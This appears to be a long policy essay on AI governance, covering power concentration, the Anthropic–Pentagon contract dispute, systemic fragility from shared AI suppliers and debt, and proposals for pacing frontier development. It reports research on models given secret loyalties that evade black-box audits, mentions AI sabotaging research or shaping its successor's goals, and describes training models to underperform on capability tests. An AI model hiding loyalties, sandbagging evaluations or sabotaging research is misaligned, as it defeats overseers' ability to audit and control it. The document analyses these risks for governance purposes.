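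The report identifies three risk factors. A head of state or military commander could openly replace human staff with AI that is loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally while serving one person's interests. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

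Secret loyalties are especially worrying if AI models help to train their successors, because a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on. That loyalty might end up in military systems that other organisations had built and checked. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that secret loyalties can escape detection. Researchers gave test models secret loyalties, which auditors who could only question the models mostly missed, although checks of the training data worked much better.

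The later steps are still speculative. Armies would have to give AI control of enough force for its loyalty to decide the outcome, and human commanders would have to fail to switch it off in time. The plotters would also have to trust it. If nobody can verify what an advanced model will do, an executive planning a coup may find that the model serves somebody else or has goals of its own.

Elected leaders expanding their own powers may be a more likely path to concentrated power than a sudden coup. According to research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, democracies now erode more often this way than through military overthrow. Such a leader could start with AI tools that the government had bought legally. Barak adds that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, and may be unable to check an executive that acts at the speed AI allows.

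### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly by being needed, because a factory without workers or an army without recruits has to change how it operates.

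As AI takes over more labour and thinking, people are needed less. Wages become a smaller share of income, so what ordinary people want has less influence on what companies produce. In culture, AI creates and spreads more of the stories and ideas, and those that spread best may not be good for their human audience. States that get their revenue from AI companies instead of wage taxes have less reason to keep the population educated, healthy and content.

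The systems also affect one another. A company that no longer depends on workers can use its wealth to influence regulation, and the new rules may then help it replace more workers. Anyone who holds back for the public's sake risks losing out to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to feed themselves. They count that as an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever rebels.

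Rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens, give the argument some historical support, since many of them are unresponsive to their people. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that institutions built in advance can survive a large change in where a state's money comes from, at least for a few decades. However, Norwegians still work and serve in the army, and no state has ever been able to do without nearly all its people's labour, so this part of the argument is a projection, though a plausible one.

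*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. Chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers, stable finance and a working legal system. If AI badly damaged those institutions, its own progress might stall. This offers limited reassurance, because a stall could come with an economic collapse, and companies could keep the supply chain working while ordinary people lost their say.

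Barak and Kulveit's group disagree about what democracy depends on. Barak expects voters to protect themselves as long as they can vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the vote gets some of its force from governments' need for the voters. A government that no longer needed anybody's work might keep holding elections, but it would have less to fear from ignoring the results. No country has yet tested which view is right.

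### Do competition and open-weight models prevent it?

Defenders of unrestricted scaling can argue that close competition guards against concentration of power. Anyone at one company who plotted to seize power would face rivals with nearly equal AI, and open-weight models and falling costs soon bring similar capabilities to universities, newspapers and small countries. Judging by the models on sale in 2026, this is a good argument.

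The argument that open-weight models spread power is weaker when developers have unreleased models, because outsiders cannot tell how far ahead those models are. Access to the same model also does not give everyone equal power. Someone who runs an open-weight model on 100 H100 chips gets advice as good as a company gets by running it on a million, but only one ten-thousandth as much AI labour. That may be enough for a journalist to investigate a ministry, but not to compete with a large company or defend a country.

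Barak himself relies on this kind of inequality when he argues that defenders can often hold off attackers if good actors have far more compute than bad ones. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the same advantage would protect the good actors from everyone else if they stopped being good.

Competition between companies also offers little protection against a head of state who can buy from all of them. Although competition is a real check today, it may not last. If AI research speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could grow too quickly for rivals or open-weight developers to close. Competition would be weakest in this scenario, which is the one that people who fear concentration worry about most.

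### Could regulation concentrate power further?

Licences, national projects and restricted access all let some people use AI that others are not allowed to use. Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, is wary of policies that reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few". Companies like OpenAI earn money from wide release, which is a reason to read him with some care, but the validity of the objection does not depend on who makes it.

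In his scenario, such restrictions begin when a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and keeps all new models from the public. Frontier AI is then used only for national security and for AI research inside the companies. China stops publishing open-weight models and starts a secret programme of its own. Each restriction looks like caution when a government adopts it, but each side fears the other, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

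Barak also thinks that a pause could entrench the companies already in front, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that had tested weapons before it. He still wants limits, but narrow ones aimed at specific, measurable risks, and he counts a verified pause among the options. He was pleasantly surprised that Plan A, which many people would expect to centralise control, calls for open research and broad diffusion of AI.

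How a rule affects the concentration of power depends on what it restricts. If a government forbids a developer to release a model but lets its staff keep using it, the gap between insiders and everyone else grows. If the developer must also wait to use the model internally, nobody has the model during the delay, and competitors get time to catch up. A cap on training stops the leader from getting further ahead, but it also protects the leader if newcomers find it harder to comply. A national project concentrates power the most, because it puts the strongest AI and the power to use force under the same person's control.

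Whether licensing rules would be worse than a free market depends largely on how steep the returns from AI research are. If they are modest, companies will stay close together, and a badly designed licence could well be the greater danger. If they are steep, the market may produce a single winner, and nobody outside that company would have the right to object.

Barak's case for wide release is less convincing for the most capable models. He argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security or for training its successor, developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. But a closed programme can vet its users, while a billion members of the public will include some who want to build a biological weapon. Barak recognises that the two settings differ, but replies that failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed ones. Both points are right, which is a reason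 to give more outsiders supervised access rather than choose between full release and total secrecy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government over two contract clauses shows how hard it can be to say who is concentrating power. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

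According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

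The courts have split. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, though it said the department was free to choose its AI vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

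Anthropic's restrictions can be seen as a check on state power or as an exercise of private power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the government's side for the America First Policy Institute, objecting to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman as saying that it had no interest in the two forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely over who should decide which military uses to allow.

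Under the definition of concentration of power used here, the refusal was a check, because Anthropic withheld only its own cooperation and could not impose its terms on anyone. The California court found that the restrictions were purely contractual, that the company had no technical means to enforce them and that it could not directly see how the department used Claude. Hegseth had other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move away from Claude. This assessment would change if Anthropic became the only supplier of an essential capability or could disable a model during an operation. It would also change if the few frontier developers all insisted on the same clause, since together they would then be making military policy.

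The same test can be applied to the government. It does not concentrate power by buying from another supplier, but banning the company's unrelated business with contractors makes refusal more expensive for every other supplier, and using the Defense Production Act would have made the company's consent unnecessary. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

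The department's defenders reply that it must be able to trust what it puts into its weapons and networks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That worry is legitimate, but it applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect.

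The refusal was a weak safeguard because the department needed only one other company to agree, and Anthropic could change its policy at any time. A law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, written by elected legislators, would bind the department whichever model it used.

### Spreading and dividing control

Barak's main remedy is to give strong AI to the people who watch the powerful, including legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor can read every document in a ministry, so officials cannot hide wrongdoing in paperwork. Its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so it might be safe to show it more secret material than any human inspector would see. Monitoring would help only if the overseers could act on what they learned and the people they oversee did not choose the monitor.

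Public AI, which a government or other public body funds and runs for general use, would make people less dependent on a few companies for access. Competing at the frontier would be very expensive, given that OpenAI's compute budget for one year is $50 billion. A public service that ran good open-weight models for schools, courts and small businesses would cost far less, though it would always be somewhat behind the frontier. It would need to be independent of the government of the day, as a public broadcaster is, because otherwise it would just give the executive another large AI system.

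People who worry about coups disagree about how much to rely on the models themselves to prevent them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to check models for secret loyalties. Barak thinks that relying on a model's character is doomed to fail. A model in a classified system has little information about events outside it, and he does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself which secrets to leak. But refusing an order is a much smaller step than leaking secrets. A short, published list of orders that no military model will carry out, such as firing on a legislature, would be predictable enough for commanders and would not require the model to make political judgments.

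Armies have long guarded against coups by dividing control among rival forces that no one person commands. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this idea to AI and adds the condition that no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose a government could recover from a takeover of its military AI in three ways: the developer could replace the model, the cloud company could cut off the chips, or soldiers could switch to manual weapons. A plotter would have to block all three. If one company both builds the model and owns the chips, an accomplice at the top of that company could block the first two, and the plotter would only have to stop the soldiers from switching.

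## Fragility

Fragility is the tendency of a system to turn a local failure into a wide or lasting one. Dependence on one company is dangerous even when nobody there intends harm, because the company can make a mistake. Critics of unrestricted scaling worry that fast, uncoordinated growth is building such dependence into hospitals, banks and power grids. Relations between rival states can also be fragile if one might mistake the other's accident for an attack.

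Fragility differs from risk in general, which people usually measure by average loss. Two systems can have the same average loss but very different worst cases.

### Ten hospitals

Suppose that ten hospitals in a region use AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and that each has a 1% chance of an AI failure on a given day. If each hospital has a different supplier and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 10 to the power of minus 20, which means it would happen on average once in about 20 million times the age of the universe. If they share one supplier, whose failures affect every hospital, the chance is 1%, and all ten fail together three or four times a year. The expected number of hospital failures is 0.1 a day in both cases.

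| Arrangement | Expected failures per day | Chance that at least one hospital fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | 0.1 | 9.6% | 10 to the power of minus 20 |
| Ten suppliers, with a tenth of each hospital's failures from a common cause | 0.1 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| One shared supplier | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

With the shared supplier, the region has fewer days on which any hospital fails, but on those days all ten fail together and ambulances have nowhere to go. If only one hospital failed, the other nine could take its ambulances. Fragility matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does here.

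The middle row is probably the most realistic, because the hospitals' different suppliers might all rent computers from the same cloud company. Even if that company causes only a tenth of the failures, all ten hospitals fail together about once every three years, and nearly all the protection that ten suppliers seemed to provide is lost.

### Few suppliers

Some of the best data on shared suppliers come from finance, because regulators survey the firms. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of these outside systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances.

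Using an outside supplier is dangerous in this way only if many others use the same one, and many do. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms worldwide used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These figures total far more than 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier. Having several helps if a firm can switch when one model fails, but not if it uses one model for fraud checks and another for customer service.

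If a bank keeps Anthropic as a backup for OpenAI, both may rent their compute from the same cloud company. The British Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system, so regulators can oversee their resilience. It has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic.

With ordinary software, one supplier's mistake has already caused widespread failures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and because that software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

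That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

A similar mistake in a frontier model could be easier to repair, because most customers use the model over the internet and its developer can restore the previous version centrally. It could also be harder to notice than a mistake that crashes computers, because a model that has become slightly worse at reading X-rays keeps producing confident reports.

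### Models that make the same errors

Using different suppliers is a good safeguard only if their models go wrong at different times. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For every pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This keeps good models from looking alike just because both are usually right.

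On the first leaderboard, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. On the second, where most questions had ten options, agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong answers. Sharing a company added only about two percentage points. On the second leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. In a separate 2025 study, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

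Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make several good models look wrong together. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and today's agents may share a different proportion of errors when they write code or run a warehouse. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that better models alone will fix the problem. Distillation may add to the shared errors by passing on the stronger model's mistakes.

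Shared errors also weaken one of the cheapest safeguards, having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

The researchers then simulated a job market, using 20 models to score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates for every job.

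However, the same study found a benefit when employers with one job each to fill all used the same model. The applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the favoured candidates got several offers and could choose. Employers did best with the newest models, whose accuracy outweighed the drawback of their similarity. Correlated errors do the most damage where people need someone else to be right when their own system is wrong, as the ten hospitals do.

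Financial markets are another such place. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's concern that AI agents at different firms could respond to similar information in ways that amplify price swings. This could happen without any agent making an error, because selling a falling asset can be sensible for each firm and still cause a crash if they all do it within the same minute.

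### Adoption ahead of safeguards

In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and introduced security problems they still struggle with. How much harm a failure does depends on the industry. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but at a water utility it could cut off the water supply.

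Infrastructure operators used to plan, buy, test and gradually introduce new technology in a predictable cycle. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* attributes the departure from that cycle partly to competitive pressure. The lack of coordination does harm here because a utility that spends two years testing a system bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to neighbours who would have suffered if the system had caused a blackout.

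Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, while AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. In a long blackout, engineers might need AI to restore the grid and a working grid to restore the AI. Data centres have backup generators, so this would not happen in the first hour, but the generators need fuel deliveries, which may also depend on AI.

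The loss of manual fallbacks turns a short failure into a lasting one. A hospital can carry on without its AI for days if nurses still sort patients by hand every week, but not if the last nurse who knew how has retired. Some early evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. In examinations without the aid, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

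Pendleton and colleagues expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse course as AI displaces workers. They do not measure how far this has gone, and their paper is better read as an argument about incentives than as a forecast. But the reasoning is sound. A fallback costs money every year and looks useless until someone needs it, so a company under pressure to cut costs is likely to drop it early.

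### Debt that depends on growth

Fast growth has also tied a large part of the financial system to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, describes the US Federal Reserve's findings on Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Fed expects the seven companies' debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. They have also made more than $3 trillion in commitments that do not count as debt.

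Over $1 trillion of the $3 trillion is for leases that have not started. The rest is mostly take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, and guarantees that cover the shortfall if equipment ends up worth less than expected. The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt. The Bank of England's estimate of the large cloud companies' potential exposure, which does include debt, is slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

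These promises let other companies borrow. A builder can use a signed lease from a big technology company to finance a data centre, and bond funds, life insurers and private lenders buy the riskier parts of the debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them.

*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) summarises the problem as "Different deals, same customer." An insurer that lends to ten data centres, all built for the same few AI companies, has spread its risk less than it may think. It is in much the same position as the region whose hospitals share a supplier.

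Some guarantees on chip-backed loans are likely to fail when lenders need them most. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's report, chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as loan collateral, and also often invest in those companies. A designer would have to pay out when used chips became cheap, and by then customers would probably have stopped buying new ones too.

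Even steady progress makes old chips less valuable. If computation per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, a chip bought in four years will deliver about five times as much per dollar as one bought today. Today's chip, competing on price alone, would then be worth about a fifth of what it cost. Lenders are relying on demand for AI to grow fast enough to keep old chips scarce.

A crisis is not inevitable. The large cloud companies have strong cash flow, and the Fed considers American banks sound. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" but found that recent market stress had spread little and that the British financial system had been resilient. The buildings and chips would survive a bust, so hospitals and banks could probably go on using AI while bondholders took losses. In the longer term, a bust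 might reduce the number of suppliers. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb failing rivals.

### Do markets and early use solve the problem?

The people who choose a fragile arrangement may not pay more for it, even though supporters of unrestricted scaling can argue that higher prices from insurers and investors make planning for fragility unnecessary. Each of the ten hospitals has a 1% chance of failure whichever arrangement the region has, so a hospital that considers only its own reliability has no reason to pay extra for an unusual supplier.

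If each failure costs $1 million, an insurer expects to pay an average of $100,000 a day whether or not the hospitals share a supplier. But if they do share one, it must be able to pay $10 million at once, which would happen on about one day in a hundred. The insurer could encourage hospitals to diversify by charging more to those that choose the most popular supplier. To do that, it would need to know who depends on whom, but most of the financial firms in the British survey did not know their vendors' systems well. The insurer could also cap its payments. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the large American companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

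Investors are aware of the danger. When the Fed asked 23 market contacts about threats to the financial system in the autumn of 2026, 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Yet the gap between the interest rates that companies and the US government pay to borrow was still below its long-run median. That figure covers all corporate bonds, and lenders may have good reasons to trust the big technology companies. But the Fed governor Michael Barr warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides", which makes it hard for investors to price that risk accurately.

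Trial and error is a better argument for speed, and it works well for common, independent faults. Ten hospitals using ten systems for a year will discover more of these faults than one hospital would. But it works badly for a fault that affects every hospital at once, because ten hospitals then learn no more about it in a year than one would. If such a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each day, there is a 69% chance that the first year passes without it. The hospitals might reasonably conclude that the system was safe and stop training staff to work without the system.

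CrowdStrike's customers found the fault almost immediately, but the update had already gone to everybody. Sending the update to a small group first would have exposed the fault. Early use therefore tests a system well if suppliers release it in stages and keep the old system running, but competition gives them reasons to skip both steps.

### What slower development would fix

Slower development would help most where adoption is ahead of safeguards. If suppliers replaced their models every two years instead of every few months, a water company could finish testing one model before the next arrived. But a limit on training would not be enough on its own, because companies could still install existing models as fast as they liked. The limit would have to apply to new uses in critical services, or operators would have to use the extra time for testing.

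Governed development would do little to reduce dependence on shared suppliers. The CrowdStrike outage involved a well-established company selling a mature type of product, and customers tend to concentrate on the best product whether development is fast or slow. Licensing could even reduce the number of suppliers. Correlated errors would probably remain too. Slower progress might delay convergence between models, but it would not make their training data more varied.

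Manual skills fade because people stop practising them, which happens whether or not the AI is improving. A hospital with a slowly changing, very reliable system may lose more of these skills than one whose system breaks every month. Regular drills would address this directly.

When a build-out is funded by debt, the timing of a slowdown matters more than its size. Slower building from the start would have left less to repay, but a sudden halt now could set off the bust that people fear, since so many loans assume continued growth. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* raises the possibility that the United States would already be in a recession without data-centre construction. Companies could still sell access to existing models during a halt, but they would need fewer new chips and buildings than they have committed to buy. A government that may want to impose limits later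 therefore has a reason to announce them early and phase them in. Debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023, and each further year of borrowing at that rate would increase the financial losses an abrupt limit would cause.

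## Governed development and the tools that set its pace

A sudden halt is the strictest form of governed development, but most recent American proposals would instead slow frontier AI down, which supporters call pacing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI progresses, going faster while security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. A pause stops progress and may restart it in a worse position. Leicht complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. That was a little harsh, because a few groups had already drafted fairly detailed rules, though no government had tried any of them.

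### Conduct and pace

Conduct rules cover how a developer works: which risks it assesses, who tests its models and what it has to report. Pace rules cover how soon it can have a more capable model. A developer could follow every conduct rule without slowing down, as with the White House accord, and could obey a pace rule while working carelessly. The two kinds of rule overlap when a developer whose model fails a test has to wait until the model passes.

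During 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic shifted his focus from how AI companies behave towards how fast they develop AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called in June for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators in every company, a pace governed jointly by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety alongside continued export controls.

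*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five principles. The first would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The third would place outside evaluators in each company with roughly an employee's access. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) compares these evaluators to bank supervisors.

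The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The fifth would set capability thresholds that no company could cross in training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

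### The race to the top

Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends largely on how companies build AI, and that one careful company can change how the others behave. He calls this the "race to the top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques that the careful company publishes, and its risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Good practices also attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few of these conversations the other companies usually become much more interested in that practice.

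Leading by example probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that are easy to copy. Embedded evaluators are a fair illustration. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and the White House accord then encouraged something similar across the industry. Slowing down is much harder to copy, because a competitor that doesn't slow down gains ground. That would explain why Amodei now wants a law as well.

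Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore runs two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws its competitors into both. If the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a bad trade. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works from second place, though less powerfully, which makes it harder to justify staying in front.

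### Steps that companies took alone

Anthropic has begun following a weak version of the framework. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

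Parekh also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and it paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Unlike the 14-day wait, this pause widens the gap between insiders and everyone else.

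OpenAI's pauses were responses to problems. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

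Outsiders find it hard to judge how much a developer gives up by taking such steps. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause, but neither could check whether the pause was real.

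*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) recommends that a company stop its capability research and move the researchers to alignment and products. If its rivals didn't follow, the company would resume the research, which limits what it can lose. It could also define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which Irving thinks is much easier than coordinating a pause across companies.

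### Four ways to set the pace

Pace rules differ in what they measure, and so in how a company might get round them.

| Rule | What auditors measure | Who decides | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Time since the developer finished the model, and whether staff use it for AI research | A legislature or agency sets the length | Improve the model in small steps, none of them "significant" |
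| Cap on research compute | The share of compute that goes to making models more capable | An agency sets the share, and auditors check how the company classifies its work | Label capability research as something else |
| Capability limit | Scores on agreed tests | An agency, or developers by agreement | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
| Safety case | The developer's argument that a model is safe | Outside assessors, backed by an agency | Put pressure on the assessors |

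**Waiting periods.** The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals drafted in about a week, suggests that AI companies let their researchers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use a new model during the wait, so the public might see what it can do before the company's researchers use it. A long wait would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. It is hard to decide what counts as AI research, for example when a model fixes a program that both the research and sales teams use.

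*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how to enforce a cap on research compute. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user and the number of chip-hours. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and an independent auditor checks the totals before the company publishes them. In the paper's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%, and gives more to safety research and misuse filters.

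The AI Futures Project's earlier version instead requires at least 70% of compute to go to customers and at least 25% to safety research, with code and results published by default. Publication would spare auditors from having to distinguish safety research from capability research, because a company that did capability research in the safety share would pay for all of it and then give the results to its competitors. But companies would be reluctant to use their best code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful.

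A company could also have its customers do research for it by buying back training data they generated with its model. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule on the pace of development needs audited compute records, because otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't monitor.

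**Capability limits.** An agency could allow AI research only with models that score below a set level on tests, or tighten the compute rules whenever scores rose too fast. Developers could respond by training models to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model a little more on the tested tasks, which would reveal its hidden abilities.

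OpenAI has suggested a different measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure.

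Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. If it gave one word a probability of a half and the next a probability of an eighth, the geometric mean is a quarter and the perplexity is four, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely words each time. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, gives a single number and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

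Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he has serious doubts about using perplexity as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its agents became far more capable. Perplexity may still be useful for tracking pretraining, but it would be a poor limit on its own.

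**Safety cases** require a developer to argue, with evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control, and to stop if outside assessors are not convinced. The AI Futures Project describes a numerical version, in which several assessors estimate the risk of an irreversible AI takeover and the government averages their estimates. Its illustrative ceiling is roughly 1% per company per month, which it admits is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

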